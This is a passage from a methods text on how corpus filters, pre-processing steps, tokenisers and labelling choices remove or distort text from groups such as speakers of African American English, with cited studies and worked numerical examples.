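Dodge and colleagues examined what the blocklist had removed by comparing versions of C4 with and without it. They grouped a random sample of 100,000 excluded documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. The blocklist was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. The researchers also read a sample of 50 excluded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged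 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the sample therefore contained what the filter was meant to remove.

The 2016 dialect classifier gave the most probable category for each document. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of the Hispanic-aligned ones, compared with 6.2% of the white-aligned ones and 7.2% of the rest.

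If a corpus has 200 documents in African American English (AAE) and 800 in white-aligned English, a filter that removes 42% of the first group and about 6% of the second leaves 116 and about 750. The AAE share falls from 20% to about 13%. If 70% of the AAE documents and 40% of the others express support for a policy, measured support falls from 46% to 44%.

The blocklist explains only part of AAE's scarcity in C4. The classifier labels 0.07% of C4's documents as AAE, and Deas and colleagues found a share of only 0.11% in the version without the blocklist, so the choice of web pages and the other filters must explain most of the shortage.

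### Errors in the dialect classifier

Deas and colleagues used the same classifier to estimate how much AAE is in 12 corpora for training language models. The share ranged from 0.007% of documents in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering. In FineWeb-Edu, a baseline of highly educational pages, it was 0.0009%.

Three native speakers of AAE, all trained in linguistics or computational linguistics, then read documents from C4 that the classifier had labelled as AAE. They found no AAE features in most of the documents, and the fewest in those with the highest classifier scores.

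| Classifier's probability of AAE | Documents in C4 | Share with AAE features, according to readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

Weighted by the number of documents, the overall share is about 42%. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The classifier was trained on tweets, and a page of keywords can contain many words common in AAE tweets without a single AAE sentence. Of the C4 documents that did have AAE features, the readers thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those appeared machine-written, and some came from companies imitating AAE on social media.

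The 42% removal rate in the C4 study therefore covers a mixture of AAE and other text. The rate for genuine AAE could well be higher, because the readers found AAE more often in documents the blocklist removed than in those it kept. The estimates of AAE's share of each corpus could be too high or too low, because the classifier both labels other text as AAE and misses AAE in documents written mostly in other varieties.

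The blocklist changed the kind of AAE in the corpus as well as the amount. Deas and colleagues used another model to detect 17 grammatical features, all of which became rarer after filtering, but by different amounts. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and much less prominent afterwards. The researchers suggest that the filter may affect speakers differently by region or class. If so, giving the remaining AAE documents more weight can restore AAE's share of the corpus but not its original mix of speakers.

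### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that annotators have labelled, then gives each new text a probability of being toxic. The analyst removes texts whose probability is above a threshold. Unlike a blocklist, the classifier can take account of other words in the text, but it also learns any bias in the labels.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared three toxicity classifiers, two word lists and two quality filters on samples from Common Crawl. They matched names in the text to a database of people and counted how many mentions each filter removed. C4's blocklist, applied to sentences instead of whole documents, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The toxicity classifiers all removed less than 1%, but two of them removed mentions of Western women at least three times as often as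 mentions of Western men. Subject matter partly explains the difference, since among Western women the filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors.

These gaps barely change the make-up of the corpus. At the blocklist's removal rates, filtering would reduce women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. Their low share before filtering matters far more, although it partly reflects the database, which draws on Wikipedia and related sources and contains more men than women.

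The choice of classifier also affects which texts a filter removes. Of the sentences that one classifier flagged as harmful, another flagged only 35.8%. Two analysts using different classifiers may therefore remove largely different sentences, even though both report removing toxic text.

### Quality classifiers

To build a quality classifier, developers choose a source they consider good, such as Wikipedia, and train a model to distinguish it from random web pages. Nobody labels any text as well or badly written, so a new text's score measures only how closely it resembles the chosen source.

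Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. The filter favoured Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They applied it to 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers and compared each newspaper's average score with data on the school and its area. Larger schools and those in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. The individual effects were modest. With other factors held equal, a doubling of local home values was associated with a score one point higher out of 100, and schools in fully urban counties scored about seven points higher than those in fully rural ones. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

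Topic had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by five points. The filter gave similar scores to news from factually reliable and unreliable outlets. For essays from an English exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did.

Lucy and colleagues found the same dependence on topic in a wider range of filters. A filter trained on pages recommended on Reddit retained 43% of game developers' pages when set to keep only the top 10% of all pages. When set to drop only the bottom 10%, it removed 31% of home inspectors' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five classifiers, but scores were not significantly related to a country's GDP. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations,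 although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors.

The broadest test for AAE is by Deas and colleagues, who ran web pages through 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, some of which prompt a language model to rate each text. Thirteen filters gave white-aligned pages higher average scores than AAE pages. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a favoured source, so resemblance to an encyclopedia does not always work against AAE. The test compared scores, so it does not show how many documents each filter would remove, which depends on the threshold.

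It also relied on pages that a dialect classifier scored at 0.8 or higher, and the readers had found AAE features in fewer than a third of the C4 documents in that range. The white-aligned pages were about 50% longer on average, which may have raised their scores. A second test used recorded conversations, song lyrics and tweets in AAE. Most filters scored the conversations highest, but the test had no white-aligned texts for comparison.

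A quality filter cannot replace a toxicity filter. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, a quality filter trained on Reddit-recommended pages kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. A filter that favours text resembling a chosen source can also remove text from that source. Dahir scored Somali documents by how many of their five-character sequences appeared in long Somali Wikipedia articles, then dropped the lowest-scoring 15%. This removed 20.6% of the Somali Wikipedia articles in the corpus. The removed articles must have been short, because all the sequences in the long ones were in the reference text.

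### Length rules and deduplication

Length rules remove fragments such as menus and error messages. C4's filters removed all lines with fewer than three words or no final punctuation mark, and all documents with fewer than five sentences. Such rules suit web pages but not social media. Dahir's minimum of 50 words removed about 9% of Somali documents, but would delete almost any tweet from 2013, when the limit was 140 characters. Even a rule that drops only tweets of five words or fewer would remove 41.7% of the AAE tweets in Blodgett and O'Connor's collection. AAE's share of the collection would fall if the rule removed a smaller percentage of the other tweets.

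Developers often combine length limits with rules on repetition and symbols. In Lucy and colleagues' data, one such set of rules, designed for DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher, removed 47% of pages from fashion sites but only 19% of pages from legal sites. Shop pages often consist of product names and pictures, with few full sentences. If researchers applied these rules in a study of small businesses, they would lose many shops and keep most law firms.

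Deduplication removes repeated texts, so that a news story that appeared on fifty sites doesn't count fifty times. To remove exact copies, software converts each text into a short code and keeps one text per code. To find near-copies, Dahir compared the three-word sequences in pairs of documents, and treated two documents as duplicates if at least 80% of all their distinct sequences appeared in both. Exact copies made up 13.8% of the original collection, and near-copies 10.6% of the documents left after the length and language filters.

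Repeated text can also be evidence, however. Suppose 1,000 people respond to a public consultation, with 600 in favour and 400 opposed. If 500 of the supporters send the same campaign letter and everyone else writes their own, support is 60% of respondents, but only 20% of the texts left after deduplication (101 of 501). An analyst should keep the copies from different senders when counting people, but can keep a single copy and record how many people sent it when studying which arguments people make.

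### Alternatives to deletion

Filtering can remove harmful material about a group along with the group's own writing. In a study by Deas and colleagues, readers judged inappropriate or stereotyping texts to be more common in C4 before blocklist filtering than after it. Even in the filtered version, they rated 28.9% of the AAE texts as inappropriate for a language model to produce and 24.5% as stereotyping. But the readers barely agreed on which texts these were (kappa was 0.19 for inappropriateness and about zero for stereotyping), so the percentages depend heavily on who was reading.

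Analysts can flag texts instead of deleting them by storing each filter's result in a separate column, then run the analysis with and without the flagged texts to see whether the answer changes. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta took a similar approach with its Llama 3 language model, detecting toxic text without removing it and using the information later in development.

If deletion is necessary, analysts can keep the excluded texts. Dodge and colleagues could measure the blocklist's effect only because they had a version of C4 made without it, and they published both versions, along with the one before cleaning. The uncleaned version takes up 2.3 terabytes, compared with 305 gigabytes for the final one, but storage is a minor concern for a study of a few million posts. Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists on web data at all. Users of ready-made corpora often cannot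 make these choices. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports on language models, most developers had not released their filtering code.

Some damaged texts can be repaired instead of deleted. In Dahir's largest source, 56% of the documents that passed the length rule contained garbled characters that software could fix.

Analysts can also compare removal rates by group after each step, because small differences accumulate. If three successive filters each keep 97% of group A's texts and 90% of group B's, 91% of A's texts and 73% of B's remain after all three. A group that started with 20% of the corpus ends with about 17%, even though no single filter seems to have a large effect. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but note that developers usually apply several in sequence.

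This comparison requires knowing which group each text belongs to. Gururangan and colleagues warn that tracking writers' demographic traits on a large scale involves a degree of surveillance. A dialect classifier avoids identifying individuals. But analysts who use one should have speakers of the dialect read samples of both the removed and the remaining texts before trusting the rates.

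## Turning text into features

After choosing which documents to keep, analysts decide which parts of the text to count. In a document-term matrix, each word has its own column, and pre-processing deletes some columns and merges others. The same rules apply to every document, but people write differently, so a rule can remove more from one group's texts than from another's.

### What each step deletes or merges

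Seven steps are common in the social sciences. The table applies each one separately to an invented sentence.

| Step | Before | After | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove punctuation | Great, another delay :( | Great another delay | The sign of sarcasm disappears |
| Remove numbers | Yes on 8, no on 4 | Yes on, no on | The proposals become unidentifiable |
| Lowercase | The US let us down | the us let us down | The country and the pronoun share a column |
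| Stem | Universities study the universe | univers studi the univers | Two unrelated words share a column |
| Remove stop words | She is not for the ban | ban | The writer's meaning disappears |
| Add phrases | They cut social security | The same words, plus "they cut", "cut social" and "social security" | Nothing disappears, but the matrix grows |
| Remove rare terms | The bairn is asleep | The is asleep | A Scots word for "child" disappears if few documents contain it |

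Stemming cuts off word endings by rule so that related words share a column. The result in the table comes from the Porter stemmer, which is popular for English. Schofield and Mimno (2016), in *Comparing Apples to Apple*, warn of other bad merges, such as "absolutely" with "absolution". Even merging "apple" with "apples" can blur the difference between the company and the fruit. A lemmatiser is slower, but it looks up each word's dictionary form and uses the grammar of the sentence, so it can reduce "left" to "leave" in "she left" and keep "left" in "turn left".

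Stop words are very common words, such as "the" and "of", that analysts delete using a ready-made list. Many lists include "not", so "She is for the ban" and "She is not for the ban" both become "ban". They also include "he" and "she", which researchers would need to study how often news stories mention women. Stop words made up about half of all words in the spoken or written stories analysed in *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025). The researchers kept them, partly because deleting them would make "looking for a slipper hidden in a castle" identical to "looking at a slipper hidden by a castle". They also worried that the distortion might vary with participants' social background, but did not test this.

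*Stop Removing Stopwords* (Dickinson, 2026) traces stopword lists to document search in the 1950s, when engineers wanted smaller indexes and words that distinguished documents from one another. Deleting common words shrank the files by 30–50%. Search engines have largely given up the practice, but text analysts still use it.

The order of the steps also affects the features. Software usually deletes stop words before it forms phrases, so "Secretary of the Treasury" yields the useful pair "secretary treasury". The same order merges two different provisions of the US Constitution, the Privileges *and* Immunities Clause and the Privileges *or* Immunities Clause. Dickinson uses both examples to argue that deleting stop words can create a legal concept in the data or erase one.

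Stemming and rare-term removal can also together disadvantage people who use non-standard spellings. Suppose 60 of 10,000 documents contain "working", 50 contain "worked" and 40 contain "workin", with no overlap. A rule that deletes words found in fewer than 1% of documents removes all three. If the analyst stems first, "working" and "worked" both become "work", which appears in 110 documents and is kept. The Porter stemmer has no rule for "workin", so that word is still removed.

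Pre-processing sometimes removes a difference that would have misled the analyst. Stop-word removal makes the AAE sentence "he running" match the standard "he is running", which means the same thing. But it also makes "he be running" match them, although in AAE that means he runs regularly.

Even a rule meant to remove damaged text can affect languages differently. In *Text Preprocessing and its Implications in a Digital Humanities Project*, Kunilovskaya and Plum (2021) cleaned English and Russian announcements of cultural events and deleted words of more than 15 characters because these were usually malformed. That rule would also delete the ordinary Russian word for a tourist sight, *достопримечательность*, which has 21 characters.

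### One corpus, 128 versions

Each of the seven steps is a yes-or-no choice, so an analyst can prepare the same corpus in 2⁷ = 128 ways. Denny and Spirling (2018), in *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning*, examined how much the results differ. They focused on unsupervised methods, which look for patterns without labelled examples, so an analyst cannot choose the version that predicts the labels best.

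One of their tests used Wordfish, a model that places documents on a single scale using only their word counts:

expected count = exp(document effect + word effect + word weight × document position)

The document effect accounts for differences in text length, and the word effect accounts for some words being more common than others. Words typical of one end of the scale have large positive or negative weights. The model estimates all these quantities together, so removing or merging columns can change every document's position on the scale.

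Denny and Spirling applied Wordfish to eight British manifestos, four Labour and four Conservative, from the elections of 1983 to 1997. The 128 preprocessed versions of the texts produced only 12 of the 40,320 possible left-right orders, so the word counts clearly contain a good deal of stable information. But two researchers who preprocessed the same manifestos differently and used the same model could still disagree about which of two manifestos was further left, and a study of whether a party moved towards the centre depends on such comparisons.

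Another test fitted a topic model to press releases from US senators. A topic is a list of words with probabilities, and the model describes each document as a mixture of topics. The analyst must choose the number of topics, often by checking how well models of different sizes predict documents not used to fit them. The best-fitting number ranged from 50 to 200, depending on the version of the data. Health care might be a single topic in a 50-topic model but split into insurance, hospitals and medical research in a 200-topic model, which would change a claim about how many subjects a senator covers.

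These ranges include versions that a careful analyst would reject in advance, so they probably overstate how much sensible analysts would disagree. The best-fitting number of topics is also not necessarily the most useful, because predictive fit is a poor guide to whether people find topics meaningful. Still, Denny and Spirling argue that theory is usually too vague to determine which pre-processing steps to use. For example, a theory of party competition may predict that Labour moved right without implying anything about whether to remove numbers from the text.

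### How preText works

Denny and Spirling's software, preText, identifies the steps that change a corpus most. It does this before the analyst fits Wordfish or a topic model:

1. It prepares the corpus in the different ways that the seven choices allow.
2. In each version, it measures the distance between every pair of documents. The usual measure is cosine distance, which is 0 for two documents that use the same words in the same proportions and 1 for two with no words in common.
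3. It ranks the pairs from closest to furthest apart.
4. It compares each version's ranks with those in the other versions, concentrating on the pairs that move most. The average movement, divided by the number of pairs, gives a score between 0 and 1. A high score marks a version with unusual results.
5. It fits a regression that explains the scores by the steps used. A positive coefficient means that a step makes results more unusual, and a negative one means that it makes them more typical.

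For example, suppose that before stemming, the distances between documents A, B and C are 0.2 for A–B, 0.5 for A–C and 0.9 for B–C. After stemming, they become 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8. A–B and A–C have swapped first and second place in the ranking from closest to farthest, so the document most similar to A is now C instead of B. A corpus of 100 documents has 4,950 such pairs.

In the preText guide's example, removing punctuation made results more unusual, while removing stop words and adding phrases made them more typical. The guide advises analysts to choose a version on theoretical grounds, then repeat their analysis with and without each step whose coefficient differs from zero, in every combination. Three such steps would require eight analyses instead of 128.

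An unusual version may still be the right one. If most versions delete "not", for example, a version that keeps it may look unusual but be the only one fit for measuring approval. Typical versions can all share a mistake, including any that the search or filters introduced earlier. The distances also cover the whole vocabulary, whereas a finding may depend on a few words, so the finding can change even if the distances stay steady. The score also doesn't identify whose documents moved.

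### When instability becomes bias

A result is unstable if it changes with defensible choices, and biased if it errs in a consistent direction. Suppose two groups support a policy equally, and three versions of the data give gaps of −2, 0 and +2 points between them. The result is unstable, but correct on average. If a search missed most of one group's posts, however, all 128 versions could give the same wrong answer.

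Instability becomes bias when the analyst settles on one version that treats groups differently, because every document then goes through the same steps and the loss falls on the same group each time. Choosing a version by its result also introduces bias. An analyst who expects a positive gap and reports the version with the largest one will publish a figure of +2, although the average across versions is zero.

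Rare-term removal shows most clearly how a neutral rule can affect groups differently. Suppose that only members of group B use a certain word, B writes a share *s* of the documents, and the word appears in a share *r* of B's documents. Its share of all documents is *s* × *r*, so it survives a 1% threshold only if:

*s* × *r* ≥ 1%

| B's share of the corpus | Share of B's documents that must contain the word |
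|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 100% |
| Below 1% | No word used only by B can survive |

Suppose B writes 200 of 10,000 documents. A word in 40% of B's documents appears in 80 documents, or 0.8% of the corpus, so the rule deletes it. The rule keeps a word that only the majority uses, in 2% of its 9,800 documents, because it appears in 196 documents, even though the deleted word is twenty times as common within its own group.

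If those 80 writers express approval only with the deleted word, a count of approving words underestimates approval in B by 40 percentage points. The estimate for the whole corpus falls by only 0.8 points, so an analyst who compares the overall results before and after the deletion would probably not notice. Document filters that have already reduced a group's share of the corpus make the problem worse, because a word must then be more common within the group to be kept.

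Some analysts use a minimum number of documents instead of a percentage. *From Gentlemen to Frontiermen* (2026), a study of masculinity in English-language fiction from 1771 to 1930, kept terms that appeared in at least 25 documents but in no more than 65% of the corpus. A minimum of 25 is 2.5% of a corpus of 1,000 documents but only 0.025% of a corpus of 100,000. In a large corpus, it is less likely than a 1% rule to remove terms used mainly by small groups.

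The same study removed characters' names by deleting every term that occurred at least 20 times in one document but appeared in no more than 10% of documents. This avoids relying on a list of names, which might omit unfamiliar ones. But it would also delete a dialect word that one novelist used often and few others used.

Analysts can apply the threshold within each group and keep a word if it is common enough in any of them. But in a group of 200 documents, 1% is only two documents, so this rule would also keep many misspellings. A higher minimum, such as five documents, removes most of them. As with document filters, analysts can also compare how much of each group's text remains after each step. If B loses more of its words than the majority does, they can read the deleted words to see whether they were typing errors or words the study needs.

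### Stemming and stop words in topic models

Schofield and Mimno tested nine ways of merging word forms, including the Porter stemmer, a lemmatiser and cutting words off after four or five letters. They fitted topic models with 10, 50 and 200 topics to scientific papers, *New York Times* articles, film biographies and Yelp reviews. Because a smaller vocabulary makes any text easier to predict, they adjusted the measure of fit for vocabulary size.

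After that adjustment, the Porter stemmer fitted the data significantly worse than no stemming. In almost all cases, merging word forms made no significant difference to coherence, which measures how often a topic's leading words occur in the same documents. Stronger stemmers generally made topics less stable when the researchers refitted the same model from a different random start. The models already tended to put words such as "restaurant" and "restaurants" in the same topic, so stemming added little.

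Cutting words after five letters did comparatively well on the Yelp reviews, where it joined "haaaa" to longer versions of the same exclamation. It also put more than 100 words in a single column, "defin", including over 60 misspellings of "definitely". Schofield and Mimno point out that this erases the distinction between good and bad spellers, a distinction that may be related to other characteristics. If spelling is related to education, the merge could help a study of opinions by counting every spelling of "definitely" as the same word, but it would harm a study of how education affects writing.

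*Pulling Out the Stops* (Schofield, Magnusson and Mimno, 2017) compared three treatments of stop words in *New York Times* articles and US presidents' State of the Union addresses: leaving them in, deleting them before fitting the topic model, and deleting them from the finished topics. A standard list of 524 stop words accounted for 40–50% of the text.

Deleting stop words made topics easier to interpret, and it made little difference whether they were deleted before or after fitting the topic model. With 50 topics on the newspaper articles, coherence was 0.060 with stop words kept, 0.127 with them deleted before fitting and 0.121 with them deleted after. Classifiers using each topic's leading words identified a document's main topic 47%, 69% and 70% of the time, respectively. The researchers recommend deleting only the most frequent words before fitting, because a long custom list risks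 producing topics that reflect what the analyst considered important. Deleting words afterwards lets others see the model's topics as they were before the analyst intervened.

Both studies used English, which has few word endings. *Establishing a Foundation for Tetun Ad-Hoc Text Retrieval* (2024) cites a comparison in which stemming generally improved document search in Portuguese, French and Spanish, but not in English. Search differs from topic modelling, but the result is a reason to test advice based on English before applying it to other languages.

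In *The Nuts and Bolts of Automated Text Analysis*, Greene, Ceron and colleagues (2016) used Wordfish on non-English political texts from Denmark, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. They expected stemming and stop-word removal to reduce the uncertainty of each speaker's estimated position, citing earlier work on German manifestos that had found this. But a more precise estimate can still be wrong if the deleted words were the ones that distinguished that speaker from others.

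Researchers still use these steps with count-based topic models. *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026) prepared survey answers for its structural topic model by lowercasing them, removing punctuation and stop words, and applying frequency limits. A structural topic model relates topics to characteristics of the writer.

### Smaller average effects in supervised classification

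A supervised classifier learns from labelled texts which words help predict the label, so it can give a useless word a weight near zero without the analyst deleting it. Texts also tend to contain several clues to the right label, so losing one may not change the prediction.

Fearn, Weller and Seppi (2021), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Algorithm Performance, Vocabulary, and Run-Time in Text Classification*, tested ten pre-processing steps with four kinds of classifier. The classifiers predicted whether Amazon reviews were positive and in which year the Associated Press published its news articles. No step applied alone changed average accuracy by more than 2.6% of its original value. Some combinations lowered accuracy on the Amazon reviews by up to about 5%, and others raised it by nearly 2%.

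Removing rare words left only 1% of the distinct words in the Amazon reviews and 0.1% of those in the news articles, but accuracy stayed at 99.3% and 99.8% of its original value, respectively. This is useful for someone who wants a fast classifier. It also means that nearly the whole vocabulary, including every word peculiar to a small group, can be removed with almost no effect on accuracy, the score analysts usually check.

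Studies disagree about whether removing stop words helps. Kunilovskaya and Plum summarise a 2020 comparison by HaCohen-Kerner and co-authors, in which it was the most effective single pre-processing step across four datasets, although the best combination of steps varied between them. Dickinson found that removal lowered F1 in all 12 tests on US Supreme Court opinions. The tests applied three standard stop-word lists, with two settings each, to two tasks: predicting whether a decision was liberal or conservative, and predicting whether it rested on constitutional law. The tests shared texts and words, so they are not 12 independent pieces of evidence.

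Dickinson then tried to build a better list by removing each of about 18,500 words in turn and refitting the classifier each time. Deleting the words whose removal had seemed to help raised F1 on new opinions by 0.0023 for ideology, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0124 to +0.0170, and by 0.0001 for constitutional law. Dickinson therefore detected no benefit, though the list might help or harm slightly. Legal phrases often depend on small words, so the result may not apply to product reviews. Still, it suggests that analysts should compare results with and without word removal before adopting it.

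### Translation across languages

To compare texts in several languages, analysts often translate them all into one. Kunilovskaya and Plum cite a 2009 survey that named machine translation, speech recognition and the scanning of printed text as the largest sources of noise in text data. Translation software has improved a lot since then, but even a correct translation can merge words. German distinguishes a male doctor, *Arzt*, from a female one, *Ärztin*, while English usually has "doctor" for both. If a German corpus mentions an *Arzt* 70 times and an *Ärztin* 30 times, the translated corpus may have 100 mentions of "doctor" and no record of which were women. A later "she" may preserve that information, but it is lost when the analyst removes stop words.

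Translation can also add information. The Turkish pronoun *o* can mean "he", "she" or "it", so software translating a single sentence about a nurse may have to pick a gender that the sentence doesn't specify. If the software usually produces "she", the English corpus will contain a link between nursing and women that the Turkish writers did not express.

Bias from translation is harder to detect if the analyst translates only one group's texts. Translation usually produces standard English, which removes spelling and dialect differences from the translated texts but not from the others. A difference between the groups may then come from the translation. Leaving out texts in other languages avoids this but excludes the people who write them. To check whether translation has merged distinct words into one, a bilingual reader can compare the original and translated words for the concepts the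 study measures.

### Subword tokenisers and truncation

Language models use a tokeniser to divide text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, instead of using one column per word. The most common method is byte-pair encoding. It starts with bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. As a result, frequent words become single tokens and rare ones remain in pieces. Vocabularies of about 30,000 to 200,000 tokens are common.

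Less common spellings tend to need more tokens. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) gives an example in which "doing" may be one token while "doin" becomes "do" and "in". The model then has to learn from context that the two pieces belong together. The rules for splitting text before the tokenizer merges characters into tokens also matter. If they always separate letters from digits, "2day" can never become a single token, however often people write it.

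Wegmann and colleagues trained small versions of the language model BERT with tokenisers that differed in vocabulary size, splitting rules and the text used to build them. They tested the models on tasks where spelling and dialect should not affect the answer, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and on tasks where these features are evidence, such as deciding whether two texts have the same author. The best tokeniser differed between the two kinds of task, and the splitting rules had the largest effect. Splitting words into smaller pieces is not always a disadvantage, since the "in" of "doin" may help to identify a writer. The dialect texts came from software that rewrote standard English by rule, so the size of the effect on people's own writing remains uncertain.

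Differences between languages can be larger. Under UTF-8, the usual standard for storing text, a basic Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a character in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, three. In the worst case, where the tokeniser splits a word into single bytes, a ten-character word needs 10 tokens in English, 20 in Russian and 30 in Hindi. Common words need far fewer if the tokeniser's sample contained enough text in that language. Wegmann and colleagues also cite research that found surprisingly little harm from unequal amounts of text where languages shared a script.

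Extra tokens can cause text to be lost when a model has a length limit, because many programs cut off whatever exceeds it, which is called truncation. Suppose a classifier reads only the first 128 tokens of each complaint. That covers about 98 words in a language that averages 1.3 tokens per word, and about 49 words in a language that averages 2.6. If people usually begin with a polite introduction and state their demand after 70 words, the classifier receives the demand in the first language but not in the second. Within one language, truncation can also remove the demand more often for groups that write longer introductions.

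Analysts can check whether a model's token limit affects groups unequally by comparing tokens per word and the share of truncated texts in each group. If it does, they can use a model with a higher limit or divide long texts into parts.

### Choices that remain when a language model reads the whole text

Current language models can process very long documents and don't need most of the traditional pre-processing steps. Their training text includes capitals, punctuation and small words, and deleting these can remove evidence. Kunilovskaya and Plum report a 2021 study by Al Sharou and co-authors in which emoji, hashtags, capitals and punctuation helped BERT-based models with some tasks.

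Embedding-based topic models, which represent each text as a vector that reflects its meaning instead of a row of counts, offer similar evidence. *S³* (2024) compared a new model of this kind with older ones on a collection of online discussions. Some of the older models beat it when the text was heavily pre-processed, but on raw text it did better than any older model did on either version. Most of the older models did no better on raw text than on pre-processed text, so the right amount of pre-processing depends on the model.

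Stop words can still cause problems in the output. BERTopic, another embedding-based model, uses vectors to group documents but word counts to describe the groups. *S³* reports that on raw text, stop words sometimes made up entire topic descriptions in BERTopic and in count-based models. Analysts can avoid this by giving the embedding model the full text and removing stop words only from the descriptions. They still need to watch for truncation, because embedding models often have much lower length limits than chatbots. BERTopic's default embedding model for English, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, normally cuts texts off after 256 tokens.

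Language models can also pre-process text. In *Investigating Large Language Models' Linguistic Abilities for Text Preprocessing*, Braga, Milanese and Pasi (2025) tested five models that are small by current standards, with about 4 to 9 billion parameters. Unlike a fixed list, a model can use context and keep "not" when the task is to measure sentiment. But the models also removed 13–30% of the English words that were not on the standard stop-word list. A model may also delete a word from one text and keep it in another, which makes unequal treatment harder to trace than with a list that deletes the same words from every text.

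The models' results also depended on the language. The model that agreed most closely with a standard lemmatiser in English matched it on 83% of English words, but on only 58–65% of words in the other five languages when given English instructions. Some of these disagreements may be words that the model got right and the lemmatiser got wrong. Using the models instead of standard tools modestly raised or lowered classifier performance. In the test on offensive tweets, average F1 was 75.6 when stop words were removed with a list and between 73.4 and 76.7 when the models removed them.

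Correcting spelling before passing text to a language model can also affect the text's meaning and the model's labels. Rewriting "he workin" as "he is working" may keep the model from labeling the text by its dialect instead of its content. But rewriting "he be working" the same way changes a statement about his habits into one about the present moment. An analyst can keep both versions, run the model on each and examine the texts whose labels change. Rewording the prompt can also change the labels, even when the text stays the same.

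Analysts who split long documents into parts should also combine each author's results before counting people. Otherwise, a trade association whose response to a public consultation fills 20 parts would count as much as 20 residents who each sent a one-part response.

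## Defining the categories and designing the labelling task

Label bias can enter a dataset before anyone labels a text. The analyst decides which categories annotators can choose from, what each one means and how they appear on the screen. These decisions affect every annotator, so hiring more annotators does not average out the resulting errors.

### From a construct to a category

Nobody can observe hostility or approval directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe how researchers infer such constructs from something they can observe, which is called operationalisation. For example, researchers might measure a text's hostility towards immigrants by the share of annotators who tick "hostile" after reading a definition. Operationalisation always rests on assumptions, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that researchers should state and test them before using the results.

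Some constructs, such as offensiveness, are contested, and a vague definition leaves each annotator to choose a meaning. If the instructions define abusive language only as "unacceptable", some annotators will count friendly swearing and others won't, so the measured rate of abuse for a group that swears a lot will depend on which reading is more common. Jacobs and Wallach advise researchers to state which understanding of the construct they are measuring.

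Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, measured how much the choice of definition matters. An earlier review of 115 media-bias datasets had found that most relied on varying and often unstated definitions. Wessel and colleagues wrote three definitions for each of four categories (linguistic, gender, political and context bias), with a short and a long version of every definition. They then asked 354 Americans to rate six news articles each, from a set of 300. Participants saw one randomly chosen definition per category and rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that the article contained that bias.

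For linguistic bias, the average rating was 3.77 when the definition concerned biased word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that shifts responsibility for an action, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. An analyst using the middle of the scale, 3.5, as the threshold would call the average article biased under the word-choice definition and unbiased under the other two. The largest differences in average rating between definitions were about 0.3 points for gender bias and about 0.2 for political and context bias.

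Lengthening a definition without changing its concept had a detectable effect only for linguistic bias, where it raised ratings by about a quarter of a point. Choosing the right concept therefore matters more than explaining it at length. The choice of concept mattered most for borderline articles in every category except context bias. Annotators' stated confidence would not identify the doubtful labels, because confident participants gave more extreme ratings but did not agree more with one another. The four language models in the study were generally more sensitive to the definition than people.

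### Merged, exclusive and missing categories

Merging categories can create a misleading gap between groups even if every label is correct. Suppose 2% of posts in both group A and group B are hate speech, and another 6% of A's posts and 14% of B's contain swearing aimed at nobody. Merging the two categories into "toxic" gives rates of 8% for A and 16% for B, and a reader who takes "toxic" to mean hateful will conclude that B is twice as hateful. Analysts can merge separate categories later, but they cannot split a merged category without labelling the texts again.

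Mutually exclusive categories cause a different error. In 2017, Davidson and co-authors published 25,000 tweets that annotators had to label as hate speech, offensive language or neither, although a tweet can be both hateful and offensive. If 10 of 100 tweets are both and another 20 are only offensive, the true rate of offensive language is 30%, but annotators who choose "hate speech" whenever both apply will record 20%. When Kern, Eckman and colleagues relabelled some of the tweets for *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), they considered the one-label rule too restrictive and let annotators choose both.

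Annotators have to guess if there is no "unclear" option, but they may use one to avoid thinking. *Quality aspects of annotated data* (Beck, 2023) reports that annotators in a hate speech experiment chose "don't know" for only about 2% of labels, so neither problem seems large overall. Those labels could still be concentrated in one group's texts. In a dataset of 10,000 texts with one label each, 2% is 200 texts. If all 200 came from a group that wrote 500 of the texts, 40% of that group's texts would have no usable label, and dropping them would introduce representation bias. The experiment used only 20 tweets, which is too few to tell whether "don't know" labels are concentrated in this way.

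### Proxies for labels

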